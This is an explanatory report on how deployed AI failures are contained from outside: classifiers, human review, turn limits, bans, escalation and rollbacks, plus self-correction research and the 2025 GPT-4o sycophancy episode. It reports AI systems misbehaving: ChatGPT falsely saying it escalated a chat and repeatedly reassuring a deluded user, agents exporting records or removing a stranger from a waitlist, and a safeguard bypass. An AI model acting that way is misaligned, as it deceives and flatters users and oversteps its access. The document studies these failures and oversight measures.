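# Human review, session termination, account suspension and escalation when deployed AI systems cannot correct themselves

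## What outside repair of an AI system means

In 2025, ChatGPT told a Canadian user, Allan Brooks, that it was escalating their conversation to OpenAI staff for review. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that OpenAI confirmed to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, that ChatGPT had no way to do this.

*External repair* is the correction or containment of an AI system's failure by a person, an organisation or a separate mechanism outside the model. In *intrinsic self-correction*, a model revises its own answer without new information from outside. If the model receives new information, such as a test result, a tool's output or a user's objection, it has *external feedback*, and any correction that follows depends partly on that feedback.

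### How a deployed model works

A language model computes its replies from a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed during ordinary use. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) explains that companies update them infrequently, if at all, during the life of a system, because every update needs training infrastructure, may damage abilities the model already had, and requires new evaluation and safety checks. So if a user convinces a chatbot that it has made a mistake, the correction does not carry over to another user who asks the same question an hour later.

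A *session* is one continuous conversation or task. The model appears to remember earlier parts of a session because it reads the earlier text again at each turn, along with the new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, which means the developer sends the full history with every request. (A feature still in beta keeps the history on Anthropic's side for a short time.) Developers may even write the model's earlier replies themselves. Because the model has no other record of the session, a false statement in the third turn is part of what it reads at every later turn.

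Some products add an outside memory, a store of notes that later sessions can search. Tablan and colleagues tested one on 97 simulated banking tasks with an *agent*, an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as editing files or sending messages, over many steps. They did not change the model's weights. When the agent learned after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, its success rate on single attempts rose to 1.6 times the baseline; when it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times. Both gains depended on feedback from outside the agent. The designers also discarded any note the agent tried to save before it received that feedback, to keep confident mistakes out of the memory.

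Separate automated models called *classifiers* monitor the model's traffic and score messages or accounts for a given kind of risk. A high score can block or divert a message, or raise a *flag*, which marks a conversation or account for attention. A user's report can also raise a flag. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was the same model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but it ran behind classifiers that diverted requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

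Detection of this kind repairs nothing unless a person or system acts on it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems classified 377 messages as self-harm content in the chats of Adam Raine, a teenager whose death led to a lawsuit against the company. Adler told Nolan that in the Brooks case OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem, but that their output did not feed into the rest of the safety process.

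### Why a system may be unable to repair itself

**The system does not detect the error.** An agent from Lovable, whose product builds web applications, wrote a login check with inverted logic that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. Nothing in the publishing process caught the flaw. More than 170 applications went out with it, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes this case among 695 documented incidents, sorted by how the interaction between person and system broke down.

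When an AI system fails, users often don't signal it. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a newer AI model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found some failure in 63% of them, and 79% of those were silent, meaning the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The 79% figure is probably too high, because most of the conversations had only one user message and so no later turn in which the user could complain. Among longer conversations, the share was 50%. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to models from 2025 and 2026, failures were much rarer, but most of the remaining ones were silent.

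A system may also be unable to correct itself for reasons inside the model. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes the information a system contains, the information it uses to reach and keep its conclusions, and the information available when it assesses its own work. A system can contain traces of an error that are not available when it assesses its work. Consistent with this, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often miss errors in their own output that they can correct when the text comes from elsewhere.

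An AI system can detect an error and continue anyway. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a model that moves through a simple grid where the right move is always known. In three of the failures, the model correctly reported that its chosen direction was blocked, then went that way anyway. These examples were picked as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

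Researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal states of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, while it processed clinical cases written by physicians. The classifier had a 98.2% chance of ranking a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one, while the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) goes further than these results support when it concludes that the model "knows that it knows" and still fails to act. The two percentages measure different things, and, as Agolli points out, the model itself may never use a pattern that an outside classifier can read.

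Even a user's plain objection during a session may not change an AI system's behaviour. According to Wang and colleagues, users of Replika, a companion chatbot, reported that its sexual advances continued, and sometimes intensified, after they had explicitly rejected them.

**The system lacks the channel or the authority to act.** According to Adler's account in Futurism, ChatGPT could neither trigger a human review of its conversation with Brooks nor see whether the conversation had been automatically flagged. Even if it had correctly judged that Brooks needed help, it could only have said so in the chat. With agents, the gap is often in the workflow. A financial firm's agent for reconciling accounts exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration, and no step required a person's approval first. Companies can add such channels, but each one gives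 the system a new power that it may misuse or apply by mistake.

**The harm has already reached someone outside the conversation.** Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while testing what it could do in a booking system. The person affected had never dealt with the agent or its user. When asked to undo the removal, the agent reported that it could not restore the person's place. It had recognised the problem and received a clear instruction, but these were not enough to repair the harm.

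### The outside remedies

Outside help is not automatic. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop of any kind in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. Reported incidents are not a fair sample of all failures, so the 80% figure applies only to the public record.

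The mildest remedies act on the conversation. *Session termination* closes a session so that it cannot continue, whether the model, a separate system or a person makes the decision. A turn limit does this after a set number of exchanges. A *handoff* transfers a conversation or task from the AI system to a person. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a customer service operation at Alibaba in which monitoring algorithms pass a chat to a worker when they detect signs of trouble, such as a customer whose request has changed into something the AI cannot handle. The worker can also step in without an alert. In both cases, the worker then takes full responsibility for finishing the chat.

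In *human review*, trained staff read a flagged case and dismiss it, act on it or escalate it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (May 2026 version) lists warnings and limited or terminated access among the possible results. It also provides for appeals, which reverse the action if they succeed. *Account suspension* removes a user's access temporarily or permanently, and a permanent suspension is called a *ban*.

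Two remedies bring in outsiders. *Crisis escalation* brings in someone who can help a person at risk, such as a helpline, a parent, a trusted contact or an emergency service. *Police referral* is a company's own decision to report a user to law enforcement, as distinct from answering a legal demand for data. Finally, a *rollback* replaces a deployed model with an earlier version or, where an agent has altered files or records, restores the data to an earlier state.

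| Remedy | Who or what triggers it | What it changes | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn limit | A fixed rule in the product | The length of a session, and so how much earlier text the model reads | The model; the user's freedom to start again |
| Session termination | The model, a separate system or a person | Whether this conversation can go on | The model; usually the account; whatever the user now believes or has done |
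| Handoff | A monitoring system, or a person who steps in | Who is responsible for the rest of the task | The model; what it has already said or done |
| Human review | A flag from a classifier or a user report | Nothing directly; staff choose a further step | The model; every case without a flag |
| Account suspension or ban | The company, through staff or automated enforcement | One user's access | The model; all other users; the banned user's access to rival products |
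| Crisis escalation | The product's automatic response, or staff | Who knows about, or is within reach of, a person at risk | The model; often the conversation itself |
| Police referral | The company | What the police know about a user | The model; the user's situation until the police act |
| Stopping an agent | A user, an administrator or a monitoring system | Whether further actions take place | The model; actions already complete |
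| Restoring data | A user or the operator | Files and records of which a copy survives | The model; messages sent and effects on other people |
| New or stricter classifier | The developer | Which requests and replies get through | The model's weights |
| Rollback of the model | The developer | The model that users get | Past harm; faults that the earlier version also had |
| Retraining | The developer | The weights | Past harm; copies of the old model still in use |

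### Containing a failure and changing the model

Most measures in the table leave the model unchanged; only a rollback or retraining changes it. Closing a session or banning a user contains a failure, and that may be all the person in danger needs. But the same model still serves everyone else, and another user who supplies similar text may well get similar behaviour.

The difference matters most when the fault comes from training. In 2025 OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's training to reward replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. According to OpenAI, as reported in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, this weakened the influence of its main reward signal. ChatGPT became sycophantic, tending to flatter users and agree with them. Closing chats would not have fixed the model, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version.

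A classifier can protect every user at once, but it leaves the model itself unchanged. In June 2026 the US government cited a demonstrated way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards and barred foreign nationals from using that model and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez writes that the company restored access in stages after training a classifier that blocked the bypass. The model still has the underlying capability, so a new phrasing that gets past the classifier could reach it.

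The public record covers containment better than changes to models. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used 9,705 entries from three incident databases to classify what organisations reportedly did after a failure. They put immediate restrictions and rollbacks in a separate category from routine monitoring and audits. They point out that retraining and engineering fixes mostly happen inside companies and are not published, whereas lawsuits and official orders make the news. A press report of a ban is therefore weak evidence that the company did nothing else. The classification also does not measure whether any response worked.

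### Two ways to be wrong

Perez uses the red stop button beside an escalator to illustrate the basic difficulty. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The opposite mistake is to press the button for no reason, which can make riders fall.

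For an AI company, a *false negative* is a dangerous case that passes as harmless, and a *false positive* is a harmless case treated as dangerous. Lowering the score at which a given classifier flags a case catches more dangerous cases but also flags more harmless ones. Raising it does the reverse. A better classifier reduces both errors, but the company still has to choose where to set that score.

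That choice is harder when cases are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Santa Clara University cites this figure along with a total of 800 million users, which works out to about 560,000 people. If a hypothetical classifier caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 554,000 people correctly and about 8 million wrongly, so only about one flag in fifteen would be right. With a stricter setting that caught 80% and wrongly flagged 0.1%, more than a third of the flags would be right, but the classifier would miss about 112,000 people.

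Human review exists partly to sort such flags before the company does anything drastic, though reviewers also make both kinds of mistake. The harm from a false positive depends on the remedy. An unneeded helpline number takes a few seconds to ignore, while a wrongful ban can cut someone off from their work and a mistaken report can bring armed police to their door. A company can therefore show a helpline number on thin evidence, but it needs much more evidence before it calls the police.

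## Turn limits and tests of self-correction, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, using technology from OpenAI, and opened it to a limited group of testers. Some of its failures were simple errors that persisted after testers corrected them. According to Pringle (2023), in *‘I want to be alive 😈’*, Bing told testers that the year was 2022 and, when they tried to correct it, told them to change their attitude.

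Long conversations had worse problems. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes a two-hour chat in which Roose deliberately steered Bing towards personal and abstract topics. After about an hour, Bing wrote that its real name was Sydney and that it loved him. Roose answered that he was happily married, and Bing contradicted him. When he asked for help buying a rake, Bing gave him advice and links, then went back to declaring its love. Earlier, what appeared to be a safety filter had deleted one message, about engineering a virus and stealing nuclear codes, but the conversation continued.

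Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that the length and range of the chat might have contributed, and that the company might try limiting conversation length. Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its intended tone. The company suspected this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the tone of the questions. Both explanations are consistent with a model that rereads the whole session, including its own strange replies, at each turn.

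On February 17 another Microsoft post, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, announced a cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, with each turn consisting of one question and one reply. Microsoft said it set the cap because very long sessions could confuse the model. Its data showed that most users found their answer within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. At the limit, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* explains that Bing would not answer until the user clicked a broom icon, which cleared the old conversation.

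A turn limit needs no classifier and no judgement about what has gone wrong, so a company can introduce it in days. A five-turn limit would have ended Roose's conversation long before the declaration of love, but the limit also ended harmless long chats and did nothing about a false answer in the first reply.

Users complained, and Microsoft began loosening the cap within a week. It announced an increase to 6 turns per session and 60 per day in *The new Bing and Edge*, which attributed the original limit to "a handful of cases" and said that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions. According to Microsoft, a counter under each reply then showed users how close they were to the limit. Microsoft raised the cap again every few weeks. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* reports that when the cap reached 20 turns per session, a Microsoft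 vice president wrote that the company had tried the change over a weekend and that everything seemed to be working well. By June 1 the cap was 30 turns per session and 300 per day, according to Okemwa's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

Thirty turns is twice the length at which Microsoft had first noticed problems. In these announcements, the company did not report how many bad replies occurred before the cap, under it, or after each increase. It also changed the model and added a choice of tones over the same months, so the effect of the cap alone is unknown.

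In April 2024 Microsoft removed the limits on turns and daily chats for business customers of Copilot for Microsoft 365 and gave them priority access to a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo (Microsoft, 2024). Some limit apparently remained in places, because a business user reported still reaching one a month later in *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new chat* (Zhamatix, 2024). When the user asked why, Copilot answered that each conversation had a maximum number of turns. That answer is weak evidence, since a chatbot can be wrong about the product it runs in, as ChatGPT was when it told Allan Brooks that it was escalating his case.

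### A second look with no new information

Turn limits are based on the assumption that a conversation that has gone wrong will not correct itself. Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues tested a narrower version of that assumption in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked whether a model can improve an answer without being told whether that answer is right. They prompted each model to answer the question, review the answer and report any problems, and then answer again using the review. They allowed up to two rounds.

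The questions came from three existing tests. GSM8K has school arithmetic word problems, CommonSenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts. The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers. For the last column, the researchers used the answer key to decide when a model should stop revising.

| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Answer key decides when to stop |
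|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

Without the answer key, no model ended above its first score. The samples were small for every model except GPT-3.5. GPT-4 answered 200 of the GSM8K questions, and its correct answers fell from 191 (95.5%) to 178 (89.0%). These models are also several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how a model released in 2026 would perform.

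In one of the failures, GPT-3.5 had to work out what a man spends in 30 days if he eats two yogurts a day and four yogurts cost $5. It correctly answered $75, but when the next prompt told it to review the answer and find problems, it reported a mistake in its calculation. That wording implies there is an error. When Huang and colleagues used a more neutral request to verify the answer, GPT-4 Turbo lost only half a point on GSM8K. None of the wordings they tried produced a gain.

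Earlier studies by Kim and colleagues and by Shinn and colleagues had reported clear improvements on the same tests. Huang and colleagues traced these to the use of the answer key. The earlier experiments stopped revision as soon as an answer matched the key, so the model could change only wrong answers. Under this rule, even random guessing would look like self-correction on a multiple-choice test. If a model got 75 of 100 five-option questions right and guessed at random on the other 25, it would get about five more right and score about 80 without correcting anything by reasoning. The rule also requires an answer key, which a company that needs the model would not have.

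Two other kinds of reported gain also shrank under a fairer comparison. The first came from having several copies of a model debate an answer. With nine responses in total, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. The second came from an earlier study that asked for sentences using a list of 20 to 30 concepts. Its first prompt did not clearly require all of them, and the review step added that requirement. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and a round of self-correction lowered coverage to 75.1%.

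### When revision raises accuracy

Simple arithmetic shows why a second look can hurt a good model. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *p* the chance that revision spoils a right answer, and *q* the chance that it fixes a wrong one. Then

accuracy after revision = *a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*q*

and revision helps only if (1 − *a*)*q* is greater than *ap*: the answers it fixes must outnumber the answers it spoils.

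If *a* = 0.9, *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.3, revision lowers accuracy from 90% to 88.5%, even though the model is six times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Of 1,000 answers, 900 are right at first, and revision spoils 45 of them. The other 100 are wrong, and revision fixes 30, which leaves 885 right. To break even at these values of *a* and *p*, the model would have to fix 45% of its wrong answers.

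The condition can also be written as *q*/*p* > *a*/(1 − *a*), so the higher the starting score, the higher the ratio of fixing to spoiling must be. A model that is right half the time gains whenever it fixes errors at a higher rate than it creates them. With the same *p* and *q* as above, it would rise from 50% to 62.5%. A model that is right 99% of the time gains only if its fixing rate is more than 99 times its spoiling rate. The same problem arises when a classifier is used to detect rare cases.

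Repeating the process does not help. If *p* and *q* stayed the same in every round, accuracy would approach *q*/(*p* + *q*), about 86% here, whatever the model's starting accuracy. In practice, both rates change from round to round because the remaining errors tend to be the hard ones.

The answer key in the earlier experiments set *p* to zero, so accuracy could only rise or stay level, however poorly the model judged its own work. Several later experiments also rule out a fall in accuracy, because they start from answers already known to be wrong and therefore measure only *q*.

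### Errors a model corrects only in someone else's text

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it doesn't use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* separates these causes by putting the same error in different places. In one version, the user writes that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the experimenter writes that statement into the model's own reply and lets the model continue.

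The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school arithmetic problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 harder mathematics problems with errors a language model actually made. Its main measure, the "blind spot", is the percentage drop in how often a model reaches the right answer when an error appears in its own text instead of the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's text and 28% of the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models on which the test could be run.

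The models corrected the same errors when they came from the user, so lack of knowledge cannot explain this gap. The training data explains much of it. Collections of example answers used to train ordinary chat models consist mostly of polished replies. In five such collections, the typical answer contained none of the words that tend to introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections drawn from reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, the typical example contained between 30 and 170 such words. Retraining a small model on only 5,306 examples from reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%. The improvement appeared in mathematics, although almost none of the examples were mathematical.

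Adding the single word "Wait" after the planted error was even simpler and worked better, reducing the blind spot by 89.3% on average without retraining. The word carries no information about the answer, so the correction still came from the model. But someone outside the model had to supply the prompt, and every item in the benchmark contains an error. A product that added "Wait" to all its replies would also prompt the model to reconsider correct ones, and the arithmetic above applies.

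The 64.5% figure is for planted errors and does not estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in use. When the study attributed models' own uncorrected errors to a user and changed nothing else, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The rest may reflect missing knowledge, in which case a second look would achieve little, however it was arranged.

### What models do with correct feedback

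*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can correct their mistakes when given close to the best feedback available. One model attempted a problem. If it failed, a second model, which could see the correct answer and in some tests a full solution, explained what was wrong without revealing the answer. The first model then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in view.

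Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below what the feedback should have allowed. Good feedback raised the score of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, to 73.3% on the AIME 2024 competition mathematics problems, nearly 27 points higher than when the model was told only that its answer was wrong. The best models still finished 15 to 25 points below their estimated ceiling on that test. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to one or two choices they had already been told were wrong, although they could have worked through the other options.

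Jiang and colleagues then looked at the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved. In 62.8% to 100% of them, depending on the test and the version, the feedback was clear and correct but the model failed to use it. Another AI model classified the failures, and human annotators agreed with it on 96% of a sample. The 100% figures deserve less weight because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and few remained unsolved. Forcing a model to discard answers it had already tried helped somewhat. The researchers found no cause. Neither the model's confidence nor its familiarity with the subject predicted which problems it would get stuck on, and different models got stuck on different ones.

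By September 2026 the strongest models had largely overcome this difficulty, at least on simple writing tasks. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write text that followed strict rules, such as using an exact number of words and including certain phrases. After each draft a program listed every violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the smallest model to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

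Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, succeeded 75.8% of the time and beat several much larger systems. The gaps between models did not come from better first drafts. When Llama and another small model, Qwen3 14B, revised the same drafts by Llama, Llama succeeded on 76.2% and Qwen on 17.1%. Using a correction appears to be a separate skill, and a model can be weak at it while performing well on other tasks.

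Depending on the task, between 79% and 90% of failed runs contained a draft exactly identical to an earlier one. The researchers then tested something close to Bing's broom icon on two small models that had begun to repeat themselves. They deleted the earlier drafts and feedback, leaving the task, the current draft and the latest list of violations. The chance that the next draft would break the repetition rose by 42 percentage points for one model and 49 for the other, but final success rose by only 10.8 and 5.0 points, to 21.7% and 8.3%. With other models and tasks, clearing the history sometimes made repetition more likely.

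The comparison with Bing is loose, since Bing's broom removed the whole conversation and these models were counting words. Still, the result suggests that clearing the context can stop a bad pattern without improving the model's performance on the task, and stopping the pattern may have been enough for Microsoft.

Real users give worse feedback than a program does, because they are vague, change their minds, and often merely repeat the question. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how much such feedback helps models improve their replies. They collected 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user objected to a reply, and asked two models to improve each reply, once with the objection and once without it. They also built 2,000 artificial cases by damaging good answers, for example by removing the condition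 from a database command so that it would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones.

| Cases | Improving model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Artificial | Qwen3 8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3 8B | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped in every row, and it helped the weaker model more. Gemini repaired most of the faulty replies even with no hint about what was wrong, which is far better than the 2023 results would suggest. But every case began with a reply that was faulty or that a user had objected to, so the experiment does not show how often the same request would have made a good reply worse. The figures for real conversations are approximate because an AI judge decided whether a reply had dealt with the objection, and its agreement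 with human annotators was weak (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

The experiment also bears on plans to have one AI system check another. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases in which only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which version was better. On the real conversations, it chose the repaired reply in 34% of the cases from the larger model and 54% of those from the smaller. In another test, Gemini 3 Flash judged repairs by the smaller model. It picked the correct one 87.7% of the time on problems it could solve alone, and 72.2% of the time on problems it could solve only with feedback. An automated reviewer that shares the weaknesses of the system under review is therefore least reliable where review is most needed, while a user's complaint can contain information that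 neither model would have found.

### Evidence that self-correction works

The 2023 finding has not held for every method. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 correction methods on seven sets of about 100 questions each. The table shows average accuracy across several models for four of the sets. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. In Reflexion, a model reflects in writing on its failed attempt before trying again. Reflexion was tested both with and without outside tools such as web search.

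| Test | Single answer | Step-by-step answer | Self-Refine | Reflexion without tools | Reflexion with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.6 | 16.5 | 40.7 | 19.3 | 26.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 75.1 | 72.6 | 81.8 | 65.0 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 67.6 | 89.9 |
| CommonSenseQA | 80.0 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 63.9 | 82.2 |

Self-Refine uses no outside information, and it beat the single answer on all four benchmarks, which is evidence against a blanket claim that models cannot correct themselves. The largest gain came where the starting score was lowest, as expected when there are fewer right answers to spoil. On GPQA, so few answers start out right that a method helps even if it is four times as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one. On GSM8K, where most answers start out right, it must be more than six times as likely to fix a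 wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

However, part of the GPQA gain may come from fixing a problem with the first prompt, as with the missing instruction in the concept-writing task. GPQA usually offers four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%, and a starting score of 18.6% suggests that the first prompt was failing for some reason other than the difficulty of the science. On GSM8K, asking the model to reason step by step did as well as Self-Refine with less computation. The method whose prompts Huang and colleagues had used for GSM8K and CommonSenseQA again did little, adding half a point on the first and losing 3.7 on the second.

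Training has changed self-correction more than prompting has. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens the attempts that end in a correct answer. If a successful attempt includes a false step that the model notices and reverses, training strengthens the reversal too. Reasoning models trained this way, or on text from such models, had little or no blind spot in *Self-Correction Bench*. After a planted error, DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 90.8% of the time, compared with 56.7% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without the reasoning training. One model trained on R1's written reasoning recovered slightly more often from errors in its own text than from errors in the user's.

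These models correct themselves in use without outside help. The outside check came earlier, when the training process compared thousands of answers with known solutions. The habit can reasonably be expected to carry over to similar problems, and its transfer from non-mathematical examples to mathematics suggests that it can extend further. Adding a separate correction procedure improves results little. Tie and colleagues count DeepSeek-V3 as a reasoning model because its developer trained it partly on R1's output. They found that its score stayed close to the original on most tests when such procedures were added.

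Tools offer a more direct route because they give the model facts it did not produce. A program either passes its tests or fails with an error message, and a calculator or search engine can return a result that contradicts a claim. In the table above, Reflexion lost almost 19 points on GSM8K without tools and gained more than 3 with them, but CRITIC, another tool-based method in the same benchmark, lost 9. Tools also check only what someone has set them to check. If someone had thought to write a test that tried to log in as a stranger, for example, it would have exposed the Lovable agent's reversed login rule.

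### From checkable answers to live conversations

Nearly all of these experiments use tasks whose answers a program or an answer key can check, such as sums, multiple-choice questions or word counts. Without knowing which answers were right, researchers could not calculate *p* and *q*. Jiang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out subjective goals, incomplete feedback and changing surroundings. A conversation with a distressed or deluded person has all three and no answer key, and the harm may lie in a long series of replies that each look acceptable alone.

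*Feedback Friction* counts a model's resistance to correction as a failure, and in that experiment the corrections were nearly always right. In a live chat, the user may be wrong. A model that accepted every correction would do very well on the benchmark, but it would also agree with a user who insisted that he had discovered a new branch of mathematics. Bing made the opposite error when it insisted on the wrong year. A chatbot has to judge whether the user is right, often without an outside source to check, and tests in which the feedback is always sound cannot measure that ability.

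Models might be able to correct their conduct more easily than their reasoning. Huang and colleagues note that models are better at judging whether a reply is inappropriate than at finding a flaw in an argument, and they cite earlier work in which self-correction made replies safer. But judging one reply well when a researcher asks is different from noticing the same problem unprompted after two hours of conversation. None of these experiments measures how safeguards weaken over a long chat, which became a public issue in 2025, or tests whether a model would end a chat at the right moment.

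A convincing admission of error is also weak evidence that a model has corrected itself. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers' ages, then revealed the correct matches and asked for an explanation. One model acknowledged its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six when it had not been given the correct matches. With three texts, the study is only an illustration, but a chatbot's fluent apology gives a user similarly little assurance. The apology only adds text to the session, and the next reply may repeat the mistake.

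## Long conversations in which safeguards failed, 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The rollout finished the next day, and by April 27 the company could see something was wrong. According to user reports collected by Georgetown Law, ChatGPT endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication and praised an absurd business idea. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

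Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. This needs no training, so it could reduce the problem within hours. On Monday, OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

### Why the update shipped

An update of this kind combines several changes that staff first test separately. This one included new ways of using user feedback, memory of past chats and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

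Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the scores generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Experienced staff chatted with the model too, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the unease of a few testers and launched the model.

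The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. The thumbs-up signal used in training had the same weakness, so user feedback helped cause the failure and then made the result look like a success.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback that the goals of the new model were plainly not the ones the company had intended. He argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that testing is the most important safety process available today, because a company that catches bad behaviour in advance can avoid using the model. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good.

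The rollback removed the April update, but the problem was older than that. Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents later sued OpenAI, died on April 11, two weeks before the update came out. Allan Brooks began the conversation that led to his delusions in May, after the rollback was complete. Both were using GPT-4o. The update made the model's tendency to agree obvious within days, and the rollback made it less obvious again. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first post on the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a much weaker tendency could affect many users.

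### Allan Brooks

Brooks, who ran a recruiting business in Ontario, had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and recipes. His lawsuit, *Brooks v. OpenAI* (2025), quotes his chats at length. Adler read the full transcript with Brooks's permission. No court has tested the lawyers' claims about why OpenAI designed the product as it did, so the quoted messages are better evidence than those claims.

Brooks began by asking ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms, and it answered correctly. When he remarked that current mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Over the following days, he and ChatGPT developed a theory that numbers are not fixed but "emerge" over time. ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics" and then told Brooks that the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and private communications.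 Brooks spent more than 300 hours on the conversation in three weeks, about 14 hours a day, and it grew to over a million words.

According to his complaint, Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. On May 13 he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop. It said it was not, and pointed to the code he had been running as proof. On May 19 he wrote that his brother thought he was having some sort of mania. ChatGPT replied that he was neither manic nor delusional, citing his requests for peer review and expert opinion as one reason.

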